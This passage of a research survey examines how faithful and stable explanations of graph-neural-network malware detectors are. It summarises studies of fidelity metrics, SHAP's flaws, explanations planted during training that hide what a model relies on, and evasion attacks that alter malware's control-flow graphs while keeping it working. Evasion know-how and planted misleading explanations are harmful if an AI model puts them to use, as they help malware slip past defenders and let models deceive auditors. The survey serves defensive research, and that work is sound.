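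Some measures also fail to penalize explanations padded with irrelevant edges. Fidelity+ deletes the whole explanation at once, so it gives the same score to one decisive edge as to that edge plus a hundred irrelevant ones. The robust version has the same defect because it deletes each edge with the same probability, however many others there are. Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges, based on the average graph in the dataset. If only one edge matters, deleting one edge at random removes it half the time from a two-edge explanation but only a tenth of the time from a ten-edge one. When they expanded GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the robust version of Fidelity+ rose only from 18 to 21, while their own score fell from 54 to 34.

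Perfect faithfulness is a poor goal for many ordinary GNNs. Azzolin and colleagues prove this for injective networks, which give different inputs different internal values. Every edge then influences the output at least slightly, so the only strictly necessary and sufficient explanation is the whole graph, whatever the network has learned. A useful explanation has to leave out edges that made a small difference, so it can only be faithful to a degree.

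### When the explanation changes but the verdict doesn't

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, define stability in a similarly formal way. If $E(G)$ is the explanation for a graph and $G'$ is a slightly altered copy with the same verdict, the explanation is stable when

$$D\big(E(G),\, E(G')\big) \le \delta$$

Here $D$ is a distance between explanations and $\delta$ is a small number. A common choice is to count how many of the top $k$ edges the two explanations share.

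If an edit changes what the classifier relies on, a faithful explanation has to change too, so a large distance does not necessarily mean that the explainer has failed. For example, suppose a simple detector adds up the weights of the parts it finds in a program and answers "malware" if the total is at least 1. Part A, the code that encrypts files, has a weight of 2. The attacker later adds part B, a harmless routine that happened to get a weight of 3 in training. In the table, $f$ is 1 for "malware" and 0 otherwise.

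| Program contains | Explanation | Total without the explanation | Fidelity+ | Total of the explanation alone | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | A and B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Before the edit, A is both necessary and sufficient for the verdict. Afterwards, either A or B is sufficient and neither is necessary. An explainer that reports only the most important part switches from A to B, so the two explanations have nothing in common. The new explanation is still faithful to the detector, because B supplies three of the five points, but it is useless to an analyst looking for the code that encrypts files. An explanation that named a part C with a weight of zero would be unfaithful, because C could not produce the verdict alone, and its Fidelity− would be 1.

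The detector is at fault here because it treats a harmless routine as strong evidence of malware, and a better explainer can't correct that. The explainer could restore necessity by reporting both parts, but the analyst would then have more code to read and no indication of which part is harmful.

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, prove a similar result for a classifier that outputs "yes" if a graph has any edge. In a graph with several edges, a single edge is a sufficient explanation, but its necessity is zero because any other edge would also produce a "yes". Their faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so it is also zero, even though the edge is a valid reason for the answer.

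Ju and colleagues make the general argument that an unchanged verdict is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. A classifier with two possible answers would give the same answer half the time even if its reasoning were random. Theory also supports the idea that some instability comes from the classifier. Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper limit on the instability of explanations based on plain gradients. This limit rises with the size of the GNN's weights, so a more sensitive network allows less stable explanations.

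However, some instability comes from the explainer itself. When Di Mauro and colleagues restarted GNNExplainer on the same graph with the same classifier, the rankings often had little in common, and none of the training lengths they tested, up to 1,600 steps, made them reliably stable. A change in the explanation after an edit is therefore evidence about the edit only if it is larger than the change a restart produces.

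Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the two causes by changing what counts as a similar input. They work with images, and count an altered image as similar only if both the image and the classifier's raw score for the predicted class stay close to the original. They show why the score matters by adding faint random noise to an image. The classifier mislabeled about half of the noisy copies, and about 85% when the noise was slightly stronger.

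Their rule would exclude the edit that adds part B, because the total rises from 2 to 5. But similar scores don't guarantee similar reasons. If the attacker replaced A with a different part that also had a weight of 2, the total would stay the same while the basis for the verdict changed completely. A stability test can make such a change less likely by restricting the inputs, but it can't rule one out from the output alone.

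### Networks that produce their own explanations

One alternative to unreliable separate explainers is a self-explainable GNN, which outputs an explanatory subgraph with its verdict. Its extractor selects the subgraph, and its classifier receives only that subgraph, so the explanation should be faithful by design.

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested four self-explainable graph networks on four datasets and compared their explanations with random subgraphs of the same size. On MUTAG, the explanations were often better than random ones. On BA-2motifs, the network PIGNN+P classified every graph correctly, but reducing the graphs to its explanations changed whether the answer was right in 59% of cases, compared with 50% for random subgraphs. Removing the explanations changed whether the answer was right in only 1% of cases, compared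 with 50% for removing random subgraphs. The network's accuracy must therefore have come from something other than the parts it marked.

An explanation can be unfaithful because information from outside it leaks into the prediction. Azzolin and colleagues note in *Reconsidering Faithfulness* that many extractors only reduce the weight of unselected edges instead of removing them, so some information from those edges still reaches the classifier. Other extractors pass on node values that message passing has already mixed with values from the rest of the graph. Computing the final graph summary only from nodes in the explanation improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Removing unselected edges had mixed results, and on one artificial dataset it reduced GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53%.

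In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, common training objectives favor the smallest subgraph that preserves the classifier's verdict. That subgraph may be the same for two classifiers that use different rules. For example, a triangle satisfies both "there is an edge" and "every node has an edge", and any single edge is a smallest explanation for either rule.

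### Explanations unrelated to the decision

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious failure. In its example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes itself and encode the answer in its explanation, selecting the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier then only has to learn that violet means "yes" and green means "no". The network is always right, but its explanation never includes a red or blue node.

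Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way if every graph contains suitable nodes for the code. The proof assumes that the extractor makes clear-cut selections, which designers generally want.

They then showed that someone who controls the training can plant such explanations. They trained three networks both to answer correctly and to mark irrelevant nodes chosen in advance, such as background pixels in images of digits or punctuation in film reviews. In 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, the explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score above 92%. The exception scored 59% on test sentences that differed from the training data, but about 97% on those that resembled it. Accuracy hardly fell. On MUTAG, for example, GSAT's accuracy went from 80.6% to 79.6%. In a further experiment, the networks learned to give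 explanations close to those humans had defined as correct while also relying on information the explanations left out, so checking plausibility would not have exposed them. Because this attack requires control of the training, it suits a dishonest vendor better than a malware author.

The planted explanations were also useful for testing the measures, because they were known to be unfaithful. Each measure used up to 50 changes per graph. Under a sufficiency measure, an explanation failed if any allowed change to the rest of the graph reversed the verdict. The table gives the percentage of planted explanations that failed each measure, as a range across the three networks.

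| Measure | Colored nodes | Digits | Molecules (MUTAG) | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fidelity+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Robust Fidelity− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Sufficiency with swapped graphs | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

The older measures miss so many because each tests only one kind of change. A test that deletes only edges can't expose a network that counts colored nodes. Fidelity− removes everything except the explanation, but if only the green node is left, there are zero red and zero blue nodes. The extractor treats this tie as a case for green, so the verdict stays the same.

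EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test that Azzolin and colleagues introduce, instead searches all graphs $G'$ that lie between the explanation and the whole graph:

$$\text{EST}(S, G) = \max_{S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two outputs, and the maximum gives the worst case. For the green node, the search would eventually reach a graph with most of the red nodes missing, and the verdict would flip. No computer can try every such graph when the input is large, so EST samples them. This is one reason it detected only about half of the planted explanations in two columns. With more tries, its detection rate rose to about 65%, while the other measures did not improve or leveled off at around 17%.

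EST also has limitations. It may reject a faithful explanation because one of the sampled graphs is unlike the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk in order to miss fewer unfaithful explanations. EST also can't detect padding, and an explanation that consists of the whole graph always passes. In the example with parts A and B, EST would accept B as an explanation, since every graph that contains B gets the verdict "malware". That would be correct, but it wouldn't help the analyst find A.

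Explanations of this kind can also arise without an attacker. Azzolin and colleagues trained the same networks normally, with settings that favor small explanations. One of them, SMGNN, recognized 87% of the digits, but its explanations highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of them. On the colored nodes, SMGNN was 99% accurate, and EST rejected 87% of its explanations. GSAT marked the digits themselves, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. On the film reviews, EST rejected none of GSAT's explanations, but only because GSAT marked the entire graph. The outcome depends on the network, the data and chance in training, and whoever trains the network has little control over it. None of these datasets contained programs, so it is unknown how often the problem occurs in malware detection.

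A cheaper check is to feed an explanation back into the network that produced it. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, report that self-explainable GNNs often mark different edges the second time. Turning down the unselected edges changes the messages that reach the others, and edges whose scores depended mainly on their surroundings get new scores. On BA-2motifs, the edges of the planted pattern kept nearly the same scores, and most of the variation was in irrelevant edges. Tai and colleagues therefore lower an edge's score $m$ according to how much it changed between the two runs:

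$$\tilde{m} = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\,m_1\big)$$

With $\eta = 1$, an edge that drops from 0.9 to 0.4 ends up at 0.45, below an edge that stays at 0.7. The correction adds 4–6% to the computing time and improved the explanations in tests. However, it can only remove edges whose scores vary. The green node would pass this check because the extractor would select it again if given that node alone.

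## How good are explanations of malware detectors when nobody is attacking?

To judge how much an attacker can damage an explanation, one has to know how good explanations are without an attacker. Most of the evidence comes from detectors that read a fixed list of features, such as the permissions an app requests. Much less comes from detectors that read graphs. Explanations vary a good deal even when nobody has edited the file, though the explainer isn't always the cause.

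### Six explainers on four security systems

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explainers on four neural networks. Drebin+ and DAMD detect Android malware. Drebin+ uses permissions, system calls and similar traits, while DAMD uses the raw sequence of instructions. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker detects security flaws in source code.

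Three of the explainers need access to the inside of the network: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, which reduces the problem of saturation. LRP divides the output among the neurons one layer at a time, working back to the input. The other three, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, need only the network's outputs. They blank out features at random, record how the outputs change and fit a simpler model to the results. LIME fits a linear model, SHAP fits one whose coefficients approximate Shapley values, and LEMNA fits a mixture of several linear models.

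Warnecke and colleagues measured accuracy much as Fidelity+ does, by removing the top features and recording how much of the network's score remained. Sparsity is high when an explainer gives most features a relevance near zero. To measure stability, they ran each explainer three times on the same file and compared the top 10 features, or the top 50 for DAMD. The table gives averages over the four networks.

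| Explainer | Score left during deletion (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.45 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Plain gradients | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 4.8 |

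Integrated Gradients and LRP came out best overall. Sparsity matters in practice to an analyst. For one malicious app, LRP assigned a relevance above 0.2 to 14 instructions, while LEMNA did so for 2,048. The three methods that use the inside of the network got perfect stability scores because they involve no random choices, so they always give the same explanation for the same file. Their explanations may still change a great deal when the file changes slightly.

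The instability of the other three is a failure of the explainer, but it is partly due to limited computation. On DAMD, their top 50 instructions overlapped by no more than 4% between runs. Some apps in that collection have more than 500,000 instructions, and Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME and LEMNA only 500 random variants of each app, far too few to separate the effects of so many instructions. More variants would probably help, but LEMNA already took more than 11 minutes per app.

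LIME, SHAP and LEMNA also learn nothing unless some of the blanked-out copies get the opposite verdict. Warnecke and colleagues required at least 5% of the copies to do so, and about a third of all samples fell short, including two thirds of the Drebin+ samples. Nearly all of these were harmless. Removing features from a harmless app seldom makes it look malicious, whereas malware often looks harmless once some of its features are gone. An analyst who wants to know why the detector let a file through may therefore get an empty explanation.

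The comparison also had a sixth criterion, robustness against attackers, which Warnecke and colleagues judged from earlier literature instead of testing.

### Explainers that disagree

In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) ran similar checks on five collections of Android malware. Their main classifiers were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and each app had 295 yes-or-no features. They tested LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two explainers that produce if-then rules, Anchor and LORE. The five explainers' average agreement was below 0.3, where 1 means identical lists of features. For one app, LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against.

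Low agreement between explainers means that what the analyst sees depends largely on which one is used. It doesn't prove that any one of them is wrong, because a detector with surplus evidence, like the toy detector, can have several sufficient explanations with little in common. Opposite signs for the same permission are harder to justify, because the analyst would draw opposite conclusions from them.

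To measure stability, Fan and colleagues explained the same apps with four nearly identical forests of 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees. LIME and SHAP scored about 0.85, while LEMNA scored below 0.4. LIME and SHAP looked far less stable in the tests by Warnecke and colleagues, even though those tests changed nothing about the classifier between runs. The number of features can't account for the difference, because LIME's overlap was just 0.45 on Mimicus+, which has only 135 features. The type of classifier may explain part of it, since Fan and colleagues found LIME and SHAP much more stable on support vector machines than on neural networks. A stability score therefore depends on both the explainer and the classifier, and it may not carry over to another detector.

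Fan and colleagues also changed the features that each explainer ranked highest and checked whether the detector's verdict changed. LIME did best. In one collection, changing its top five features reversed the verdict for 71% of the malware, and changing more of its top features reversed nearly all verdicts.

A further test compared explanations within and between 36 malware families. LIME's explanations for two members of the same family had an average similarity of 0.84, against 0.23 for members of different families. For SHAP, the figures were 0.45 and 0.10. Fan and colleagues treat the differences between members of a family as small perturbations and conclude that explanations change too easily. This is partly a fault of the test, because two members of a family are different programs and the classifier may recognize them by different features.

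Explanations can also disagree because the detectors differ. Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, applied eight explainers to a PDF malware detector with an accuracy of 99.6%. Integrated Gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, listed the same top ten features in the same order, but LIME and SHAP shared only three of their top ten. None of the ten features from Integrated Gradients was a count of JavaScript elements. Warnecke and colleagues, also using Integrated Gradients, had found that these counts dominated the detection of malware in Mimicus+, a similar network with the same 135 features. Both explanations may be correct, since two accurate networks can rely on different features, especially as Warnecke and colleagues reduced each feature to a yes or no.

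### Random changes to control-flow graphs

The most direct evidence about graphs comes from Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*. They trained a three-layer graph convolutional network on the control-flow graphs of 2,146 malicious and 510 harmless files, and it was 94.7% accurate. They then compared GNNExplainer and PGExplainer with three gradient methods: Integrated Gradients, saliency (plain gradients) and guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network.

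For the consistency test, they made 20 altered copies of every graph, ten by removing random nodes and ten by removing random edges. The number of removals from a graph with $|X|$ nodes or edges was

$$n = \lceil \log |X| + 0.01\,|X| \rceil$$

With natural logarithms, a graph with 1,000 edges would lose 17 of them. The trained network stayed the same throughout. Shokouhinejad and colleagues kept a copy only if it received the original verdict and if the network's internal summary of the graph remained close to the original. (The condition as printed requires a cosine similarity below a threshold of 0.01 to 0.03, which would select very different graphs, so they presumably mean cosine distance.) They computed Fidelity+ and Fidelity− for the explanations of all the remaining copies and defined inconsistency as the gap between the highest and lowest score:

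$$\Delta = \max_i F(G'_i) - \min_i F(G'_i)$$

The three gradient methods had the best fidelity and were the most consistent. PGExplainer came next, and GNNExplainer was the least accurate, as it had been in the test of CFGExplainer. The gap was generally narrow for Fidelity+ and somewhat wider for Fidelity−. Some of the gradient methods' advantage comes from their design, because their results don't vary between restarts as GNNExplainer's do.

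The test has a serious weakness because it compares the explanations' scores, not the explanations themselves. In the toy program, the path through the encrypting block and the rival explanation that omits it have almost the same fidelity scores. An explainer that switched from the first to the second after an edit would look almost perfectly consistent, but an analyst would no longer see the encryption. Small differences in scores are therefore evidence that explanations remain about equally good by the fidelity measures, but not that they still mark the same code.

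The changes were also random, so they show the average effect of removing parts of a graph, whereas an attacker looks for the one edit that does the most damage. The copies lost nodes and edges but never gained any, and Shokouhinejad and colleagues did not check whether the altered graphs still corresponded to working programs.

The test results also depend on how the subgraph is built from the explainer's edge scores. Taking the highest-scoring edges wherever they are often leaves disconnected fragments, which are unlike the graphs the network was trained on. Shokouhinejad and colleagues instead started with the highest-scoring edge and repeatedly added the best edge that touched the part already selected. When the subgraph kept less than 90% of the edges, this nearly doubled the network's accuracy on GNNExplainer's subgraphs, even though its edge scores were the same. Much of the low accuracy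 therefore came from feeding fragments to the network. But the ranking of the explainers did not change, so GNNExplainer's scores also seem to be worse than those of the explainers ranked above it.

If malware steals passwords in one function and sends them away in a distant one, the connected method may show the analyst only one of the two, because it selects a small connected subgraph. The accuracy figures should be compared with a baseline of about 81%. That is the share of files that are malicious, so a network that called every fragment malware would be that accurate on test data with the same mix.

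Combining the rankings of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation improved accuracy on the subgraphs a little further. But no combination of explainers can show which instruction in a block matters, because in this kind of detector a block's features summarize all its instructions together. In *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026) replace each block with a chain of its instructions so that the explainer can mark them individually. Because this makes the graph so large, they first have to merge neighboring blocks and select a promising region.

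### How SHAP can credit a feature that the detector ignores

Analysts often use SHAP to explain detectors that work from lists of features. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, September 2026) examines what SHAP's numbers mean. SHAP uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the features, as SubgraphX does for parts of a graph. This requires the detector's output when only some of the features are known, and there are two common ways to fill in the rest.

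Interventional SHAP fills in missing values with values from other files, chosen at random. It might combine one program's header with another's imports (the outside functions a program uses). Mohseni and colleagues prove that whenever groups of features depend on each other, these mixtures follow a different distribution from real files. The explanation then depends partly on how the detector handles files that could not exist. Deletion causes the same problem in graphs.

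Conditional SHAP avoids this by filling in values that usually occur together with the known ones. But it can credit features that the detector never reads. Suppose a detector uses one feature, and $m-1$ others carry exactly the same information. Shapley values average over every order in which the features could become known. Whichever comes first reveals everything, and the rest add nothing. Each of the $m$ features comes first in $1/m$ of the orders, so each gets

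$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{m}\big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the output for this file and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average output. With four such features, the one that the detector uses gets a quarter of the credit.

The information doesn't have to be identical. If the detector's output $g(B)$ depends only on feature $B$, an unused feature $R$ with the value $r$ still gets

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R=r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\big)$$

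For example, a detector might output 1 if a file's bytes look random, as encrypted data do, and 0 otherwise, with half of all files getting a 1. The file to be explained gets a 1 and also has an unusual section name, which the detector ignores. If 90% of files with that name get a 1, the name gets a credit of ½(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2, and the randomness gets the remaining 0.3. In another collection, only 30% of files with that name might get a 1. The name's credit would then be −0.1, so it would count as evidence that the file is harmless, even though the detector and the file are the same.

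These proofs hold the detector fixed, so the failures come from the explainer, specifically from what it measures. Conditional SHAP measures what a feature reveals about the verdict, which can be useful to know but is different from whether the detector used that feature.

Mohseni and colleagues then checked whether real data meet the conditions of the proofs. They used three collections of Windows programs (EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS) and two kinds of detector built from decision trees, LightGBM and XGBoost. Both detectors separated malicious from harmless files well on all three collections. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the features describing byte frequencies, randomness and text strings were clearly correlated. In EMBER-2024, features of the header, the digital signature and the imports were informative mainly in combination. These results show that the features are far from independent,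 but Mohseni and colleagues did not measure how often the credit for an unused feature changes sign in practice.

They did test how credit is diluted by adding exact copies of features to EMBER-2018. For 20 features with one copy each, the formula predicts that the originals lose half their credit. With LightGBM, their total credit fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%. In a longer series with up to 100 copies per group of features, the average loss was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost. XGBoost's results were erratic. The median loss was only 28.9%, but some groups lost more than 80% and a few gained credit.

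The results match the formula closely, but the experiment is weaker evidence against SHAP than the proofs are. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, but they attribute the results to LightGBM using only some of the copies and XGBoost breaking ties between them. This implies that they retrained the trees with the copies included. If so, the new trees would use some of the copies, and a faithful explanation should give those copies credit. The detector could have changed even though its accuracy was the same before and after.

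None of these detectors takes a graph as input, but SubgraphX could have similar problems because the programs it creates by blanking out nodes are as artificial as SHAP's mixtures. Mohseni and colleagues still recommend SHAP as a limited diagnostic tool, provided that analysts state which data they compared the file with and have an expert check the result.

### When the detector is at fault

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, used the explainer TRUSTEE to find out whether a Windows malware detector had learned to recognize harmful behavior or merely the packing that disguises code. TRUSTEE trains a small decision tree to imitate the detector and ranks the features the tree uses. They repeated the training on different samples to keep chance results out of the ranking, then looked up the top features in the files by hand.

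The experiments used six training sets, each with 4,396 packed malicious files and about as many harmless ones. In the first set, all the harmless files were unpacked, so the detector could score perfectly by recognizing packing. The share of harmless files that were packed rose with each set, until every file in the last set was packed. Even with that set, most of the top features were traces of packing tools, file metadata or fragments of text. Over all the experiments, at least 85% of the top features had nothing to do with malicious behavior. The tree that imitates the detector may not use exactly the same features, and a person had to decide what counts as behavior. Still, such a large share suggests that the detector and its training data are at fault.

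Warnecke and colleagues found that all four systems they examined used features unrelated to security. Drebin+ treated a touchscreen requirement, an entry in the app launcher and internet access as signs of a harmless app, although malicious apps often have them too. VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons and brackets. Test accuracy had revealed none of this, which is the best argument for auditing a detector with explainers before a security team relies on it.

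Explanations have also helped locate malicious code. LRP and Integrated Gradients, applied to the detector DAMD, marked the same sequence of instructions in every member of the GoldDream family. The sequence belongs to a function that intercepts text messages and phone calls and stores their details, which the malware later sends to a server. DAMD receives only raw instructions, with nothing to indicate which ones are suspicious.

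Fan and colleagues report a similar success for LIME, whose top features matched descriptions by human analysts. For Svpeng, which locks a phone's screen and demands money, LIME selected the permission to draw over other apps. This is weaker evidence than the GoldDream case because the 295 features came from research papers on malware, so almost any selection from them would look like malicious behavior.

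It is less clear whether analysts find explanations useful. Bhusal and colleagues showed their eight rankings to one specialist with more than ten years of experience, who would have used only those that ranked the average position of images in the PDF as the most important feature. The specialist was choosing explainers by how plausible their rankings seemed, and also wanted to know why the features mattered, which a ranking can't show.

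Language models can put the missing reasons into words. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes a system that compares a program's functions with known code and writes an explanation. To check 500 explanations, the paper splits them into 2,148 claims, such as that the code decrypts its text strings in a certain way. A judge that did not know which system had written each explanation found 91.1% of the claims supported, 6.3% partly supported and 2.6% unsupported. A claim about the code can be true without having affected the verdict, so this check does not establish that the explanations are faithful, although *AsmRAG* presents it as a test of faithfulness.

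Unstable explanations may still be useful as a warning. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) proposes a triage system for malware in computer memory that handles files with unstable explanations differently from files with confident verdicts and stable explanations. Such a system would need a deterministic explainer, or at least a measurement of how much its explainer varies on unchanged files. If the explainer were as erratic as SHAP was in Warnecke and colleagues' test, its own randomness could cause most of the warnings.

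## How far can attackers change a program's graph and keep the malware working?

Shokouhinejad and colleagues changed control-flow graphs at random, without requiring that the resulting program still work. A malware author has to keep the program working, because ransomware that looks harmless but no longer encrypts anything is useless. Attackers can therefore use only some of the changes that would fool a classifier, and experiments differ widely in how strictly they apply that restriction.

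### Changing the numbers or changing the program

A feature-space attack changes only the graph or the numbers given to the classifier. A problem-space attack changes the program itself, which must still run and do the same damage. In the toy program, the link between B2 and B3 contributes most to the detector's score, so a feature-space attacker would probably cut it first. Cutting that link in the program itself would make the encrypting block B3 unreachable, since only B2 jumps to it.

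*PhantomCall* (2026), which presents a recent attack on function call graphs, defines the problem-space attacker's task as finding a program $m^*$ such that

$$P(m^*) < \tau \quad \text{and} \quad m^* \sim m$$

Here $m$ is the original malware, $P$ is the detector's reported probability of malware, $\tau$ is the alarm threshold, and $\sim$ means that the two programs behave the same way. A feature-space attack drops the second condition. To use the result, an attacker must then find a program with exactly those features, which researchers call the inverse-mapping problem. According to *REPLICANT* (2026), problem-space attacks avoid this problem by starting from changes to real code whose effects on the features are known.

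A successful problem-space attack produces a real program that evades the detector, whereas a successful feature-space attack shows only that the classifier misclassifies some input close to the original, which may not correspond to any program. The feature-space result is still useful to a defender as a worst case. If no change to a particular set of ten features can reverse a verdict, no real edit that affects only those features can either.

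Failed attacks prove much less. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a detector might recognize every working variant of a piece of malware, and then no attack of this kind could succeed. But nobody can list all the working variants of a real program, so repeated failures don't show that a detector recognizes them all.

### Does the edited malware still work?

No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on evidence of varying quality. Some argue that their changes can't affect behavior. Others check that the edited program installs or starts. A stricter test is to run both versions in an isolated machine and compare the system functions they call.

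Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, used this stricter test for their attack, MalGuise. If $s$ and $s^*$ are the two sequences of calls, the distance between the programs is

$$d(m, m^*) = \frac{\text{Lev}(s, s^*)}{\max(|s|, |s^*|)}$$

where Lev is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. If the original makes 100 calls and the edited version makes the same calls plus ten more, the distance is 10/110, or 0.09.

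Some malware acts partly at random and behaves differently each time it runs, so requiring a distance of zero would be too strict. Ling and colleagues therefore ran the original files twice and set the limit at the 99.5th percentile of the distances between the two runs. This makes the test lenient for most malware, because the most erratic files determine the limit for all of them. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't guarantee the same behavior in every environment.

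Weaker checks can be badly misleading. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) formalized problem-space attacks and the conditions under which they exist. It also reported an attack that took less than two minutes, on average, to turn Android malware into a variant that evaded a hardened detector. In *DroidBreaker* (2026), Scano, Soi and colleagues tested the attack's published code on 100 apps. The code built only four apps against Drebin, a detector that adds up weights for an app's permissions, system calls and similar traits, and none against SecSVM, a hardened version of Drebin.

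Scano and colleagues then repaired the code in two steps and compared it with another published attack, ADE, and their own, DroidBreaker. They ran the apps on a real phone and recorded calls to sensitive system functions.

| Attack | Apps that installed | Apps that ran without errors | Apps that also kept their calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 attack, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2019 attack, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
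| 2019 attack, second repair | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

(For the second repair, their text gives 38 apps instead of 32.) Every attack in the table would have passed an installation test. The comparison comes from the makers of a rival attack, but a crash at startup is hard to misinterpret. The strict test can also count failures that the attack may not have caused. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures also occurred when Scano and colleagues took the original apps apart and reassembled them without any changes.

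In the retest, the repaired 2019 attack on Drebin was meant to change an average of 5.0 features per app but changed 20.7, because the added code brought other code with it. Counting only the planned changes can therefore make an attack look much subtler than it is.

### Attacks on control-flow graphs

Neither Drebin nor SecSVM takes a graph as input. In *Adversarial Learning Attacks on Graph-based IoT Malware Detection Systems* (2019), Abusnaina, Khormali and colleagues attacked a detector that used one indirectly. It was a convolutional neural network, a type best known from image recognition, and its input was a list of statistics about a program's control-flow graph. The malware came from internet-connected devices such as sensors and voice assistants, and the attacker had white-box knowledge.

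Abusnaina and colleagues first tried eight generic methods that alter the graph's statistics directly, with a misclassification rate of 100%. One of the statistics was density, the number of jumps divided by the number of possible jumps between different blocks. The toy program has six blocks and eight jumps, so its density is 8/(6 × 5), or 0.27. A generic method could raise the density to 0.5 without changing the number of blocks or jumps, but no such graph exists. Abusnaina and colleagues checked that each statistic stayed within its allowed range, which doesn't ensure that any graph could have all the values at once. They acknowledge that the generic methods don't guarantee a working program.

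Their second method joins a harmless program's graph to the malware's, and it also got all the malware classified as harmless. They argue that this method preserves the malware's function by design, which is weaker evidence than running the original and modified malware and comparing their behavior.

*Semantics-preserving Reinforcement Learning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tests an attack on two GNNs, a basic graph convolutional network and a variant called DGCNN, both trained on graphs from 8,000 Windows programs. The black-box attacker sees only the detector's probability and inserts instructions that do nothing into existing blocks, leaving the jumps unchanged. The attack evaded both networks every time. Inserting such instructions at random succeeded in 45% of cases against the first network and 72% against the second, and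 the best of the four baselines exceeded 90% on both. After Zhang and colleagues retrained the detectors on examples of the attacks, their attack still succeeded 85% of the time, while the best baseline's success rate fell to 16%.

The argument that the malware still works again rests on the kind of change, since instructions that have no effect shouldn't alter what a program does. But Ling and colleagues and *PhantomCall* both classify the attack as feature-space because it produces an altered graph and no program file.

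Zapzalka, Salem and Mohaisen describe a gray-box attack on a DGCNN in *Semantics-Preserving Node Injection Attacks Against GNN-based ACFG Malware Classifiers*. The attacker knows that the detector is a GNN and which features it uses, but not its weights or training data. The attack adds blocks that never run and connects them to the program's own blocks, so that message passing carries their influence into the rest of the graph. Its evasion rate was 94.83%, compared with 79.50% for an earlier attack and 27.44% for a baseline, and it changed the graph slightly less than either. Zapzalka et al. argue that the attack preserves the program's behavior because the added blocks never run.

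MalGuise, the attack by Ling and colleagues, produces complete Windows files. The two graph-based detectors it targeted were Magic, which uses control-flow graphs, and MalGraph, which also uses the function call graph. The attack is black-box, except that the attacker knows the detector analyzes graphs without running the program. It reorganizes a few blocks of code, changing both their contents and the links between them.

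The results depend on the detector's alarm threshold. Ling and colleagues tested thresholds that produce false alarms for 1% or 0.1% of harmless programs. Keeping false alarms to 0.1% requires a higher threshold, which makes evasion easier because malware only has to score below it.

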